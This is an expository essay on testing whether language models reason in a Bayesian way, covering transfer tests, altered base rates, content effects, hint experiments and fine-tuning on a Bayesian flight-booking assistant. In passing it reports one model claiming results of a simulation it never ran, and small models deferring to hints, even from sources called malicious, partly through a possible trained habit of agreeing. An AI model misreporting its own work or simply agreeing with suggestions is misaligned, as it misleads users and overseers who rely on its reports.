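A language model that comes closer to the optimum than people do is better at the task but, for the same reason, a worse substitute for people in research. At high effort, the models in the button game lost half as many points to bad inference as people did. This doesn't mean their method was more Bayesian, because people may have used the same method under tighter limits. For example, a person may have to remember earlier results, while a model's prompt can contain all of them. Harootonian and colleagues similarly suggest that people may fall back on simple rules when teaching because reasoning about a student takes effort. They propose limiting the number of tokens a model can use to see whether it falls back on the same rules.

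Research on human vision can separate errors caused by noisy perception from errors caused by a poor strategy. *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration* found that a simple linear rule described people's judgments better than a Bayesian observer did. The researchers then simulated how accurate each person would have been with the same sensory noise but an optimal rule. People were less accurate than their simulated counterparts, so part of their lost accuracy came from their strategy. Researchers could test a language model the same way by measuring how noisily it reads the evidence and giving the ideal observer that noise.

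A model's resemblance to people is easy to overstate when both are good at the task. If a model's answers and people's answers each correlate at 0.9 with the correct ones, they will correlate with each other at 0.81 even if their errors are unrelated. In the teaching study, seven models' scores across the maps correlated with people's at 0.76 to 0.89. Some of this correlation may come from the maps, since anyone who chooses a little carelessly will score worse where only one link is good. It is more informative to compare the errors that remain after subtracting the ideal answers, or to compare people with a simulated ideal teacher with some noise added.

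If those errors do match, the model may have learned them from human writing, or it may share a human limitation, such as forgetting early evidence. The errors may also be the best response to a difficulty that both face, as when people and Llama 4 Maverick pull uncertain estimates towards the middle of the range. A model trained on human behaviour doesn't necessarily use human strategies. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, did little better than guessing in the button game, and its fitted parameters were far from those of people.

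An older experiment shows how hard it can be to say whether a model or people are wrong when they disagree. Han and colleagues told people and GPT-4 that some animals had an unnamed property and asked which of two arguments was stronger. GPT-4 matched most of the patterns that people showed reliably, with one clear exception. People tended to find "flies have it, so bees have it" stronger than "flies and orangutans have it, so bees have it", while GPT-4 preferred the argument with the extra animal.

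Under Bayes' rule, a second example can weaken or strengthen a conclusion, depending on the priors. Suppose a property belongs to insects only (prior probability 0.4), to all animals (0.1), or to a scattering of species, each with a chance of 0.3 (0.5). Learning that flies have the property raises the probability that bees have it to 0.84. Learning that orangutans also have it rules out "insects only" and lowers the probability to 0.78. If the first two priors are swapped, the probability is still 0.84 after learning about flies, but it rises to 0.93 after learning about orangutans. Han and colleagues recognise that a model may differ from people because it reasons better, but they doubt that this is the case here, because GPT-4's explanations often relied on the idea that more examples always make a conclusion stronger. That rule would give the same answer under both sets of priors, so stating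 the priors in the prompt and then changing them would show whether GPT-4 was using it.

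## Telling inference from pattern completion by changing the problem

A medical test detects 90 per cent of the people who have a disease and wrongly flags 9 per cent of those who don't. If 1 per cent of the population has the disease, someone with a positive result has about a 9 per cent chance of having it. A language model could reach this answer in three different ways.

A language model may remember the answer to a probability problem, since similar problems appear in many textbooks and articles, usually with similar numbers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, describes a version about breast cancer screening in which the answer is about 7 per cent. If the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 10, the model may instead calculate the answer by multiplying them. Or it may have seen so many such problems that it has learned to map the numbers in the question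 directly to an approximate posterior, without writing out a calculation for each case. This is called *amortised inference*. Most of the computation happens in training, so each new answer requires little.

A calculation, a remembered answer and a learned mapping all produce 9 per cent, but changing the numbers can tell them apart, as with the chip problem in the first section. At a base rate of 30 per cent, the correct answer is 81 per cent. The calculation gives 81, the remembered answer stays near 9, and the learned mapping comes close to 81 if training covered similar numbers. *Pattern completion* means answering by resemblance to training text, so that the answer does not follow changes in the stated prior or evidence.

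### Why good text prediction can be Bayesian

Language models learn by predicting text, and a short derivation shows that the best possible predictor of text is an ideal observer. Learning this way therefore does not, by definition, limit a model to pattern completion.

Let x be the text so far and p(y | x) the true probability that the next token is y, among all training texts that begin with x. A model that gives y the probability q(y | x) incurs a *log loss* of −log q(y | x) when y comes next. Its expected loss is

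−sum of p × log q = −sum of p × log p + sum of p × log(p ÷ q)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is the forward KL divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The predictor with the lowest expected loss is therefore p(y | x).

Now suppose that every text comes from a hidden source θ, such as a bag of chips, an author or a topic. Then

p(y | x) = sum over θ of p(y | θ, x) × p(θ | x)

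and Bayes' rule gives p(θ | x) in proportion to p(x | θ) × p(θ). This is the posterior predictive. The prior p(θ) is simply how common each source is in the training text.

For example, suppose each text lists chips drawn from either the 70:30 bag or the 30:70 bag, and both bags are equally common. After "red, red, blue, red", the probability of the mostly red bag is 0.845, and the best probability to assign to another red is 0.638, which has an expected loss of 0.655 nats. A predictor that treats the mostly red bag as certain assigns 0.70 and has an expected loss of 0.663 nats. One that uses the sample proportion assigns 0.75 and has an expected loss of 0.685 nats.

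The derivation identifies the best predictor, but it doesn't show that training produces it or how a network would compute it. A table with an entry for every possible sequence of chips would have the same loss. But after thirty draws, the table would need more than a billion entries. The surplus of red over blue is a single number, so a network of limited size can store it much more easily.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same reasoning to explain how a model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continued with "Polish". On this account, the network infers the hidden "concept" that the examples share, here nationality, because inferring such concepts helped it predict its training text.

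Inferring the concept is harder because prompts don't look like training text. A biography usually moves from someone's nationality to their occupation, not to another person's name, so each jump between examples is misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues modelled documents as *hidden Markov models*, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and produces a token each time. They proved that the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided that each example gives more evidence for the concept than a jump can give against it. Suppose each example favours "nationality" over "occupation" by a factor of 20 on average, and a jump can mislead by a factor of 5 at most. The odds on "nationality" then grow at least fourfold per example on average, and from even odds they pass 1,000 to 1 after five examples. If each example favoured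 it by only a factor of 3, a jump could outweigh an example, and the theorem would not apply.

The proof assumes that the network predicts its training text perfectly and that the prompt's concept is among those in the training text. It also covers only which answer the network ranks first, so the probabilities could still be wrong. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, and the networks learned from examples. But their accuracy depended on the order of the examples, and larger networks did better than smaller ones with the same training loss. The theory doesn't explain the larger networks' advantage.

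### Inference about text and inference about the question

For a list of coin flips, there is no contrast between inference and pattern completion. A good enough pattern completer has to infer what produced the flips, because the best prediction of the text is the same number as the posterior predictive for the coin.

For most questions, however, a system can be Bayesian about the text without being Bayesian about what the text describes. Suppose a network reads numbers imperfectly, so that the altered medical problem, with its base rate of 30 per cent, favours "81" over "9" as the next number by only 5 to 1. If problems of this kind end in "9" twenty times as often as in "81" in the training text, Bayes' rule gives odds of 4 to 1 on "9", which is a sound prediction of the text but a badly wrong answer about the patient.

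*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) takes a more sceptical view, holding that "reasoning" is strictly a feature of the format of a model's output, unrelated to the logic of the system that generates it. It describes a language model as a Markov process, which applies the same fixed mapping to produce each token. The description is accurate, but it also fits a computer running a program for Bayes' rule, so it can't settle whether a language model performs inference. The martingale violations that Falck and colleagues found are better evidence, since they concern what the models predict. *AutoElicit* treats the question as one to test separately for each task, which seems wiser than a general verdict either way.

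*Why think step by step?* (2023) trained small language models on artificial data about related variables. When two variables had often appeared together in training, the model gave the probability of one given the other almost perfectly, without any written steps. When it failed, its answer tended towards the overall frequency of the variable it was predicting, as if it had no evidence. So a correct answer without written steps isn't a sign of recitation, and a learned mapping may be excellent on familiar problems but revert to overall frequencies on unfamiliar ones.

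The contrast between inference and pattern completion therefore still holds, but as a difference of degree. A remembered answer, a narrow mapping and a general method differ in how far an evaluator can change the problem before the answers stop following Bayes' rule.

### Transfer tests

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argued that a process must perform near-ideally to be called Bayesian, but that such performance is only weak evidence that it is. They described a process that combines visual cues almost optimally but bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory. It learns by trial and error which response works for each pairing of prior and likelihood, in effect filling in a look-up table.

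*Transfer* has been proposed as a stronger criterion. A transfer test changes only one of the prior, likelihood or goal and checks whether the answer changes at once as Bayes' rule requires. An observer that represents the prior separately can combine it with a new likelihood immediately, whereas one that uses a look-up table has no entry for the new pairing until it learns one from feedback.

*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* reports such a test. People guessed the horizontal position of a hidden octopus from eight dots scattered around it. One octopus tended to stay near its usual place and the other moved about more, which people could learn because they saw the true position after every guess. The best guess is a weighted average of the octopus's usual position and the centre of the dots. The weight on the dots should be

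prior variance ÷ (prior variance + dot variance ÷ 8)

For the more mobile octopus, whose positions had a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the screen's width, the weight is 0.99 for tightly clustered dots and 0.85 for moderately scattered ones. After 900 trials with these two kinds of dots, the experimenters introduced widely scattered dots, for which the weight should fall to 0.58.

The 26 participants did not give the new dots significantly less weight than the moderately scattered ones. They had learned the priors well, since their guesses without dots had almost the right spread. But their weights for the new dots failed to improve over the remaining 600 trials, so they didn't behave like a look-up table either. In a second experiment, the researchers told 12 new people that one octopus moved "quite a bit". This group did give the new dots less weight from the start, though still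 far more than the ideal. A third group saw all three kinds of dots from the beginning and was also suboptimal, so the surprise of a new likelihood wasn't the only problem.

People do better when the likelihood is familiar. In an experiment by Sato and Kording that the same article describes, participants learned a new prior with one kind of evidence and then immediately applied it, without feedback, to another kind they had met earlier. *Are we really Bayesian?*, a later experimental study of transfer, points out that transfer in earlier experiments worked for kinds of evidence that people knew from training or from life, but hardly at all for a new kind. A language model that fails a transfer test may therefore be doing what a person would do, and one that passes has done something that people often can't.

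An evaluator can easily give a language model this test by stating a new prior or likelihood in a fresh chat, where the model has had no feedback to learn from. But psychologists control what their participants practise, while nobody outside the company knows exactly what a commercial model saw in training, so a likelihood that the evaluator thinks is new may have been in the training data. The rest of this section covers several studies that changed the stated priors and likelihoods. The next section covers tests of transfer after fine-tuning, where the experimenter does control the practice.

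### Pairs with the same best policy

Another design changes the prior and the cost function together so that the optimal policy stays the same. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) switched people between such prior–cost pairs in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*.

The bar task from the second section contains such a pair, since the best cutoff is 11.55 cm either when three bars in four are A-bars or when wrongly saying "B" is penalized three times as heavily as wrongly saying "A". Someone who found the cutoff by trial and error has no reason to move it after a switch from the first situation to the second, because it still works best. Someone who keeps track of the prior and the penalties has to relearn both. Their cutoff will move to 11 cm if they notice the new frequencies first, or to 12.1 cm if they notice the new penalties first, before eventually returning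 to 11.55 cm.

The test treats a temporary mistake as evidence of Bayesian learning. Sohn and Jazayeri applied it to two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained as Bayesian. The results supported that explanation for judging time intervals, but not for adjusting movements when the visual feedback is rotated. The same person may therefore use a Bayesian strategy for one task and trial and error for another.

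To test a language model, the evaluator could show it labelled bars with the points each answer earned, switch to a different pair of prior and error penalties halfway through the prompt, and track the model's cutoff. A simpler version states the prior and penalties, then adds that both errors now carry the same penalty. The cutoff should stay at 11.55 cm if it came from the prior and drop to 11 cm if it came from the penalties. A model that had learned only the cutoff would respond the same way in both cases. Nobody appears to have run either version on a language model.

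### Changing the base rate

The medical test problem shows how to choose the changes. The table gives the correct answers to four versions of the problem, and the answers that three shortcuts produce. In the last column, the base rate stays at 1 per cent but the test wrongly flags a tenth as many healthy people.

| Method | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% | Base rate 1%, false positives 0.9% |
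|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 9% | 53% | 81% | 50% |
| Remembered answer | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Report the sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Subtract false positives from sensitivity | 81% | 81% | 81% | 89% |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes that people, including physicians, make the mistake of reporting the sensitivity. The subtraction rule gives the correct answer when the base rate is 30 per cent, so a model could recite the textbook answer to the familiar version, subtract in the unfamiliar one, and get both right. It would get the version with a base rate of 10 per cent wrong, which is why changing the problem once is never enough.

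A table of this kind cannot rule out a learned mapping that covers the whole range. If each of the three numbers can be any whole percentage from 1 to 99, the problem has 970,299 versions, which are too many to list in a textbook but could all be covered by a smooth function. Versions that writers have little reason to invent are more revealing. For example, if a test flags 9 per cent of the sick and 90 per cent of the healthy, a positive result lowers the probability of disease from a base rate of 30 per cent to 4 per cent.

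*ProteinWorld*, discussed two sections ago, used random numbers in its problems, and reasoning models still computed nearly exact posteriors. Those models therefore can't have been recalling the answers to those problems.

Stated base rates have much less reliable effects when the rest of the problem isn't numerical. *Represented but misread* (2026) told models what share of a set of texts were written by AI, then had them judge whether each text was. Raising that share from 20 to 80 per cent, for example, should add 2.77 to the log odds of "AI" for every text. Models without post-training changed their log odds too little, while some post-trained models changed them too much, by an amount that depended on how the base rate was worded. Part of this overreaction occurred because post-trained models gave more extreme log odds in general, in response to the texts as well as the base rate. Relative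 to the differences in log odds between texts, the effect of the base rate rose with post-training in most model families but fell in one.

The study uses the Bayesian shift as a reference rather than a norm, because a sensible person may give less weight to a stated base rate if conditions could have changed. This caution is fair, but it doesn't justify a response that depends on how the sentence is phrased.

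A clinical study shows how easily the Bayesian reference answer can become unclear. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) kept a patient's current data fixed and changed only the risk estimate in the previous assessment, setting it to 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent. The models then judged the risk that the patient would need a ventilator or drugs to support blood pressure. This design isolates the effect of the prior very well, but the correct size of that effect depends on what the earlier estimate was based on. If it was based on information separate from the current data, raising it from 10 to 90 per cent should add 4.39 to the log odds. If the current data already contained everything behind the earlier estimate, the answer shouldn't change. The prompt for a transfer test therefore has to include the source of the prior.

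Comparing common and rare cases without changing a stated prior gives weaker evidence. In *MoBayes* (2026), GPT-5.4 was much worse at diagnosing rare diseases than common ones, while a system that passed the language model's reading of the symptoms to a separate Bayesian program did about equally well on both. *MoBayes* attributes GPT-5.4's gap to how often diseases appear in the training text. That may be right, but an ideal observer would also do somewhat worse on rare diseases. If one disease is fifty times as common as another and the symptoms favour the rarer one by 20 to 1, the common disease is still the better diagnosis, and the observer will misdiagnose every patient with those symptoms who has the rare one. Stating the prevalence in the prompt and then changing it would distinguish poor recall of frequencies from sensible use of them.

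### Changes that should make no difference

An answer must also stay the same when the change is irrelevant. A model that always answers 9 per cent passes every test of this kind, and one that reacts to any new number may pass the tests of the base rate, so the evaluator needs both kinds. For the medical test, suitable changes include:

- **Wording:** "91 per cent of healthy people test negative" instead of "9 per cent of healthy people test positive"
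- **Order:** the base rate comes last instead of first
- **Names:** an invented disease replaces breast cancer
- **Irrelevant detail:** the prompt adds that 30 per cent of the clinic's patients arrive by bus

The detail about bus passengers is useful because a model that takes any prominent percentage for the base rate will answer 81. Names can carry information, so an evaluator should choose them carefully. Vitali and Banaji varied whether the man or the woman had performed surgery, but sex is itself evidence about who is likely to be a doctor, so the two versions need not have mirror-image answers. As in the coherence tests, an evaluator should also repeat each version to measure the noise.

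Evaluators can also check whether the test problems overlap with the training data. If the training text is public, they can search it for long runs of words from the test. Finding none is reassuring but doesn't rule out paraphrases or translations. If the text is secret, they can write new problems, draw the numbers at random, or compare the model's accuracy on published problems with its accuracy on new ones of equal difficulty. A large drop on the new ones suggests memorization. None of these checks can show that the training data contained no problems of the same type, and it certainly contained problems that use Bayes' rule.

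### Probable answers and believable conclusions

Two older lines of research looked for pattern completion by changing something logically irrelevant. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) changed how common the correct answer was in ordinary text. It produced the GPT-4 results in the first section, where the model could count thirty letters but not twenty-nine. The explanation has the same form as that of the careless reader above. If the network's reading of a list favours 29 over 30 by 3 to 1 but 30 is ten times as common in text, the probability of answering "30" is 10/13, or 77 per cent. Such errors come from a kind of Bayesian inference applied to the wrong problem. The paper adds that knowing what these systems are for makes some of their successes more impressive, such as a next-word predictor being able to decode a cipher at all.

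In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same team (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for reasoning removes the effect. They ran some of the tasks on o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. On rare versions of common tasks, such as forming acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first, o1 did far better than earlier models and about as well as it did on the common versions.

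Near-perfect scores can hide a difference between common and rare versions of a task, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order. When the messages were improbable, it decoded the common cipher, which shifts each letter by 13 places, better than a cipher that shifts by 12. On the two kinds of acronyms, o1 scored 100 and 99.9 per cent but used far more hidden reasoning tokens on the rare kind. o1 is long out of date, but harder tasks and token counts are also suitable for testing newer models that score near 100 per cent on the original tasks.

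The other line of research concerns *content effects*, where the believability of a conclusion sways judgments of whether it follows. For *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems in the style of classic experiments, so that the problems couldn't have been in the models' training data. "All students read. Some people who read write essays. Therefore some students write essays" is invalid, because the essay writers may all be other people. People often accept it anyway, but they are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form whose conclusion is that some students are professors. The language models of the time had the same bias. On simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, neither people nor models showed a significant effect.

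Results vary widely among recent models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested fourteen models on arguments where logic and belief agree and on arguments where they conflict. Twelve of the models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
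|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

The effect has nearly disappeared in the best models, although their scores are so high that it might return with harder arguments, as it did for o1. A reasoning mode isn't enough to remove it, since the Qwen model has one. Neither is size, since the smallest model in the last three rows may well be GPT-OSS-20B.

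Scores that reward indifference to content can rank random guessing above an accurate system. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that divides accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + content effect). With both in percentage points, a system with an accuracy of 95 and a content effect of 5 scores 34, while random guessing, with an accuracy of 50 and no content effect, scores 50.

Content effects matter for Bayesian tests. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) notes that people's existing beliefs can also override statistical evidence. A prompt that puts the base rate of breast cancer at 30 per cent conflicts with a model's training data, so the model might give a low answer either because it repeated the textbook answer or because it discounted the stated base rate. Using the same numbers for an invented disease would distinguish the two.

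### Hints from unreliable sources

The clearest test of how language models respond to a changed likelihood uses hints. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small reasoning models multiple-choice exam questions and added a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)". In other versions, the hint came from a friend or a dog. They sampled up to 500 answers per question with and without the hint, having the model reason in writing before each answer, and measured how much the hint changed the log odds of the suggested option.

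The answers changed much as Bayes' rule prescribes for evidence of fixed strength. On average, a hint from a given source added roughly the same amount to the log odds of the suggested option, whether that option had started at a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and left the ratios between the other options almost unchanged. From this result alone, an evaluator might have concluded that the models weigh testimony as an ideal observer would.

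The next experiment shows why that would have been a mistake. Guo and colleagues stated how accurate the source was. If it is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, then it names X with probability r when X is correct and (1 − r) ÷ 3 when X is wrong, so

shift in log odds = log [3r ÷ (1 − r)]

The Bayesian shift is zero when the source's accuracy is 25 per cent, because the source is then only guessing. It rises by 5.89, from −1.85 at 5 per cent accuracy to 4.04 at 95 per cent. Over the same range, the average shift rose by 1.46 in Qwen 3.5 2B and by 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models still moved towards the suggested option when the prompt said that the source was guessing, or even that it was never right.

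When the professor said that the answer was *not* X, both models moved away from X, with its log odds falling by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But they failed to treat a low accuracy as evidence against the suggestion, which takes a step of inference.

A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" increased the log odds by about 0.44 on average, enough to raise an option's probability from 0.25 to 0.34. A hint from a dog added at least 2, which would raise the same probability to at least 0.71. The prompt doesn't specify the malicious actor's strategy, so there is no exact reference for this case, and the result is alarming but imprecise. The effect also varied widely. In the reasoning that Guo and colleagues examined, the model sometimes rejected the suggestion because of its source and sometimes treated it as an instruction.

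One proposed possible cause has nothing to do with evidence. Suppose that training gives a reward R for choosing the hinted answer, with a penalty of strength β for departing from the original model. The best response to that incentive is to add R ÷ β to the log odds that the original model gives the hinted answer on the same prompt. An update of constant size can therefore come from a habit of agreeing. Rewarding a small artificial network equally for agreeing with an informative source and a useless one did shift it substantially towards the useless one. Nobody knows whether this happened in the real models, because their training details aren't available.

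The models in these experiments have 2 to 4 billion parameters, so the numbers may not apply to the leading models of 2026, but the method does. The results also show the value of a transfer test better than any others here, because the models' answers looked Bayesian until the likelihood changed.

### Following the wrong rule on request

An evaluator can also change the updating rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* had language models play a court that hears evidence in three rounds, taken from real trials at London's Old Bailey. The prompts specified either Bayes' rule or one of several rules that describe how biased people update.

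One of these moves only part of the way from a reference belief to the Bayesian posterior:

answer = χ × reference belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian posterior

If the prior is the reference belief and χ is 0.5, the answer to the medical problem would be 5 per cent at a base rate of 1 per cent and 56 per cent at a base rate of 30 per cent. In a "motivated" variant, the court chooses χ by weighing accuracy against the comfort of staying near a favoured belief. Another rule raises the prior and the likelihood to separate powers, as in Benjamin's formula. Under that rule, halving the weight of the prior would give answers of 50 and 87 per cent at the same two base rates.

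Large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, could approximate all of these rules, while small ones often failed. This suggests that large models can do more than reproduce familiar answers, since few texts work through a court case with a half-strength prior. It also weakens the case for calling a model inherently Bayesian because its answers match Bayes' rule. A model that can follow several rules may follow Bayes' rule because the prompt seemed to ask for it, and may follow another rule under a different prompt.

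The evidence is weaker than it would be for a numerical problem because the models saw descriptions of the testimony but no figures for its strength, so they had to supply the likelihoods themselves. Their answers could approximately match just by shifting in roughly the right direction. Running the same rules on the medical test, with random values of χ, would show whether the models can apply them exactly.

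### What written reasoning settles

If a model writes "0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063, 0.27 ÷ 0.333 = 0.81", it has produced a valid derivation from the numbers in the prompt. When it does this for many random versions of the problem, memorized answers are no longer a serious explanation. The written steps also show where an error came from. A model that writes 0.01 when the prompt says 30 per cent has used the textbook base rate, while one that writes 0.3 and then divides wrongly has made an arithmetic error.

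A model may not have carried out the steps it writes. In ProteinWorld, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of a simulation it had never run. The steps can also be bad. In the hint experiments, Qwen wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition", and writing out their reasoning did not stop the models from following sources described in the prompt as useless. Even a correct derivation may not have influenced the answer, if the model had already settled on that answer.

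Replaying a model's reasoning can test how much it influences the answer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) took 30 cases in each subject area, used five different pieces of reasoning for each case, and sampled five probabilities after each piece from Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. It then computed how much of the variation between answers to the same case came from the choice of reasoning. A share near 1 means the answers depend heavily on the reasoning, and a share near 0 means they vary about as much after identical reasoning as after different reasoning. A high share doesn't show which part of the reasoning matters, however. If the reasoning ends with "so about 80 per cent", the model may be copying that figure and ignoring the rest.

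Editing a single step would be more informative. In the medical problem with a base rate of 30 per cent, the evaluator could let the model write that the likelihood ratio is 10, change this to 100, and let it continue. An answer of 98 per cent would mean that the model was using the written number. An answer of 81 per cent would suggest that the written steps did not affect the answer, unless the model had noticed the mistake and corrected it in writing. When a model writes nothing before it answers, there is no step to edit, and the evaluator has to look for evidence inside the network.

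## Training a model to imitate the Bayesian answer

Researchers can teach a model to imitate an ideal observer by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small set of chosen texts, in this case examples of an ideal observer's reasoning. A close match afterwards is weaker evidence of inference, because the training aimed to produce that match. But the experimenter now knows which examples the model was trained on and can measure how far the skill extends beyond them.

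Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran this experiment with small open models. (In other research, such as *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, "Bayesian teaching" means choosing explanations that will shift a learner's beliefs towards a target.)

### Flights for 624 users

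The model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The user then reveals which flight they prefer. After each round, the experimenters test the model on 100 new sets of three flights without giving it the answers. Random guessing scores 33 per cent.

Each user has four weights, one per feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights. Excluding the user whose weights are all 0 leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 users. Feature values range from 0 to 1, and the user picks the flight with the highest weighted sum of features.

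The Bayesian Assistant starts with all 624 users equally probable. The likelihood of an observed choice is 1 for users who would have made it and 0 for all others, so each choice eliminates the users who would have chosen differently. The assistant then averages the weights of the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores highest under those averages.

A smaller version has only two features, duration and price, and so 24 possible users. Suppose the user prefers a flight with duration 0.6 and price 0.2 to one with duration 0.2 and price 0.9. Twelve of the possible users would make that choice. Their average weights are 0.29 for duration and −0.54 for price, because the user may like cheap flights, long flights or both. The next choice is between a long flight (duration 0.9, price 0.4) and a short one (duration 0.1, price 0.5). The assistant recommends the long flight, which nine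 of the twelve would choose. This is reasonable given the first choice, but it is wrong if the user is one of the other three, who like flights to be both short and cheap.

In the full task, the assistant is right 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Qiu and colleagues call this the best performance any system could achieve, which is not quite true, because averaging the weights maximizes the user's expected reward, while the score counts how often the assistant picks the user's preferred flight. If two remaining possible users slightly prefer one flight and a third strongly prefers another, the assistant may recommend the third user's flight and will probably be wrong.

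### Scores before training

The best of the eight untrained models, Llama 3 70B, improved from 45 to 58 per cent between the first and last rounds. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45 to 51 per cent, and Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37. The 720 people who played the assistant went from 39 to 47 per cent. Each played it for one user from a subset of 48. Some of these people seemed to rely on simple rules, such as always choosing the cheapest flight.

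Poor inference is only part of the reason for the low scores. When the experimenters described the Bayesian Assistant's posterior in words in Gemma's prompt, Gemma still picked the right flight only 38 per cent of the time. It apparently couldn't turn known preferences into a choice. When they asked Gemma for the user's preferences and applied the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule to its answers, accuracy was 48 per cent.

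The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none has a reasoning mode. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* compared people with a range of language models and found that extended reasoning greatly improved inference, so these baselines are weak evidence about current models.

### Learning from guesses and from correct answers

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each user. In one version of the training data, the recommendations came from the Bayesian Assistant, and in the other from an "oracle" that knew the user's preferences and was always right. The table shows percent accuracy after five rounds on flights and on two tasks absent from the training, hotels and shopping. The last column shows the Bayesian Assistant's score for flights and hotels. Shopping has no exact Bayesian answer, so for that task the column shows the score of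 the same model after training on shopping itself.

| Task and model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 | 81 |
| Flights, Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 | 81 |
| Flights, Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 | 81 |
| Hotels, Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 | 81 |
| Hotels, Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 | 81 |
| Hotels, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 | 81 |
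| Shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 | 84 |
| Shopping, Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 | 82 |
| Shopping, Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 | 81 |

Surprisingly, models learn better from a Bayesian assistant that is often wrong than from an oracle that is always right. Mistakes in general don't help, because Gemma reached only 45 per cent accuracy when the oracle gave a random wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. The assistant's prior matched the simulated users, but this explains only part of the advantage. Gemma still reached 66 per cent when trained on Bayesian guesses made with a prior opposite to its own expectations.

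Qiu and colleagues suggest that the assistant's guesses teach a model to maintain uncertainty. A more specific explanation is that the guesses follow from the evidence, while the oracle's correct answers often don't. In the two-feature example, nine users choose the long flight and three choose the short one after the same evidence. The oracle's conversations therefore contain both answers, while the assistant's always contain the long flight. With unlimited data, a model trained on the oracle would learn to give the long flight its posterior predictive probability of 0.75, so it could recommend at least as well as the assistant. With limited data, it must estimate that probability from noisy examples. However, Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement from using more conversations. If that is also true of the oracle's conversations, it counts against this explanation.

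A second possible explanation is that the oracle's students never practise learning from a correction. The oracle is always right, so its simulated users only confirm its choices. In the test, the student makes mistakes and has to learn from replies such as "I prefer Flight 2". The noisy oracle's conversations did include corrections, but their random answers were also bad examples to copy. A cleaner control would keep the assistant's conversations, including the mistakes and corrections, but train the model to give the correct answer in each round.

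Another experiment suggests that a good teacher has to be predictable. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate Bayesian agents on three puzzles in which the player gathers information by asking questions or guessing: working out hidden logic circuits, recommending a film and guessing a secret word. On the circuits, both an exact Bayesian agent and an approximate one solved every puzzle. But students that copied only the exact agent's actions solved 64 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the approximate agent's students. This may be because the exact agent's choices among equally good questions were harder to predict, though Li and colleagues say their evidence for this is only suggestive.

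### A general skill or a learned procedure

The fine-tuned models also improved on flights with two to eight features, some of which were not in the training data. In the hotel task, each hotel had a distance, a price, a rating and amenities. The shopping task was the hardest, with real product descriptions and hidden goals such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Gemma gained 39 points on flights, 29 on hotels and 19 on shopping. The advantage of training on the Bayesian model's guesses over training on correct answers shrank on shopping, and for Qwen it was no longer statistically significant.

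In the Google Research blog post *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) conclude that the new skills were "not task-specific" and that models can internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference. The results rule out memorization of flights as the explanation. But all three tasks offer a set of options, reveal the user's choice and assume fixed tastes, so a model could do well on all of them with a much simpler procedure than Bayesian inference.

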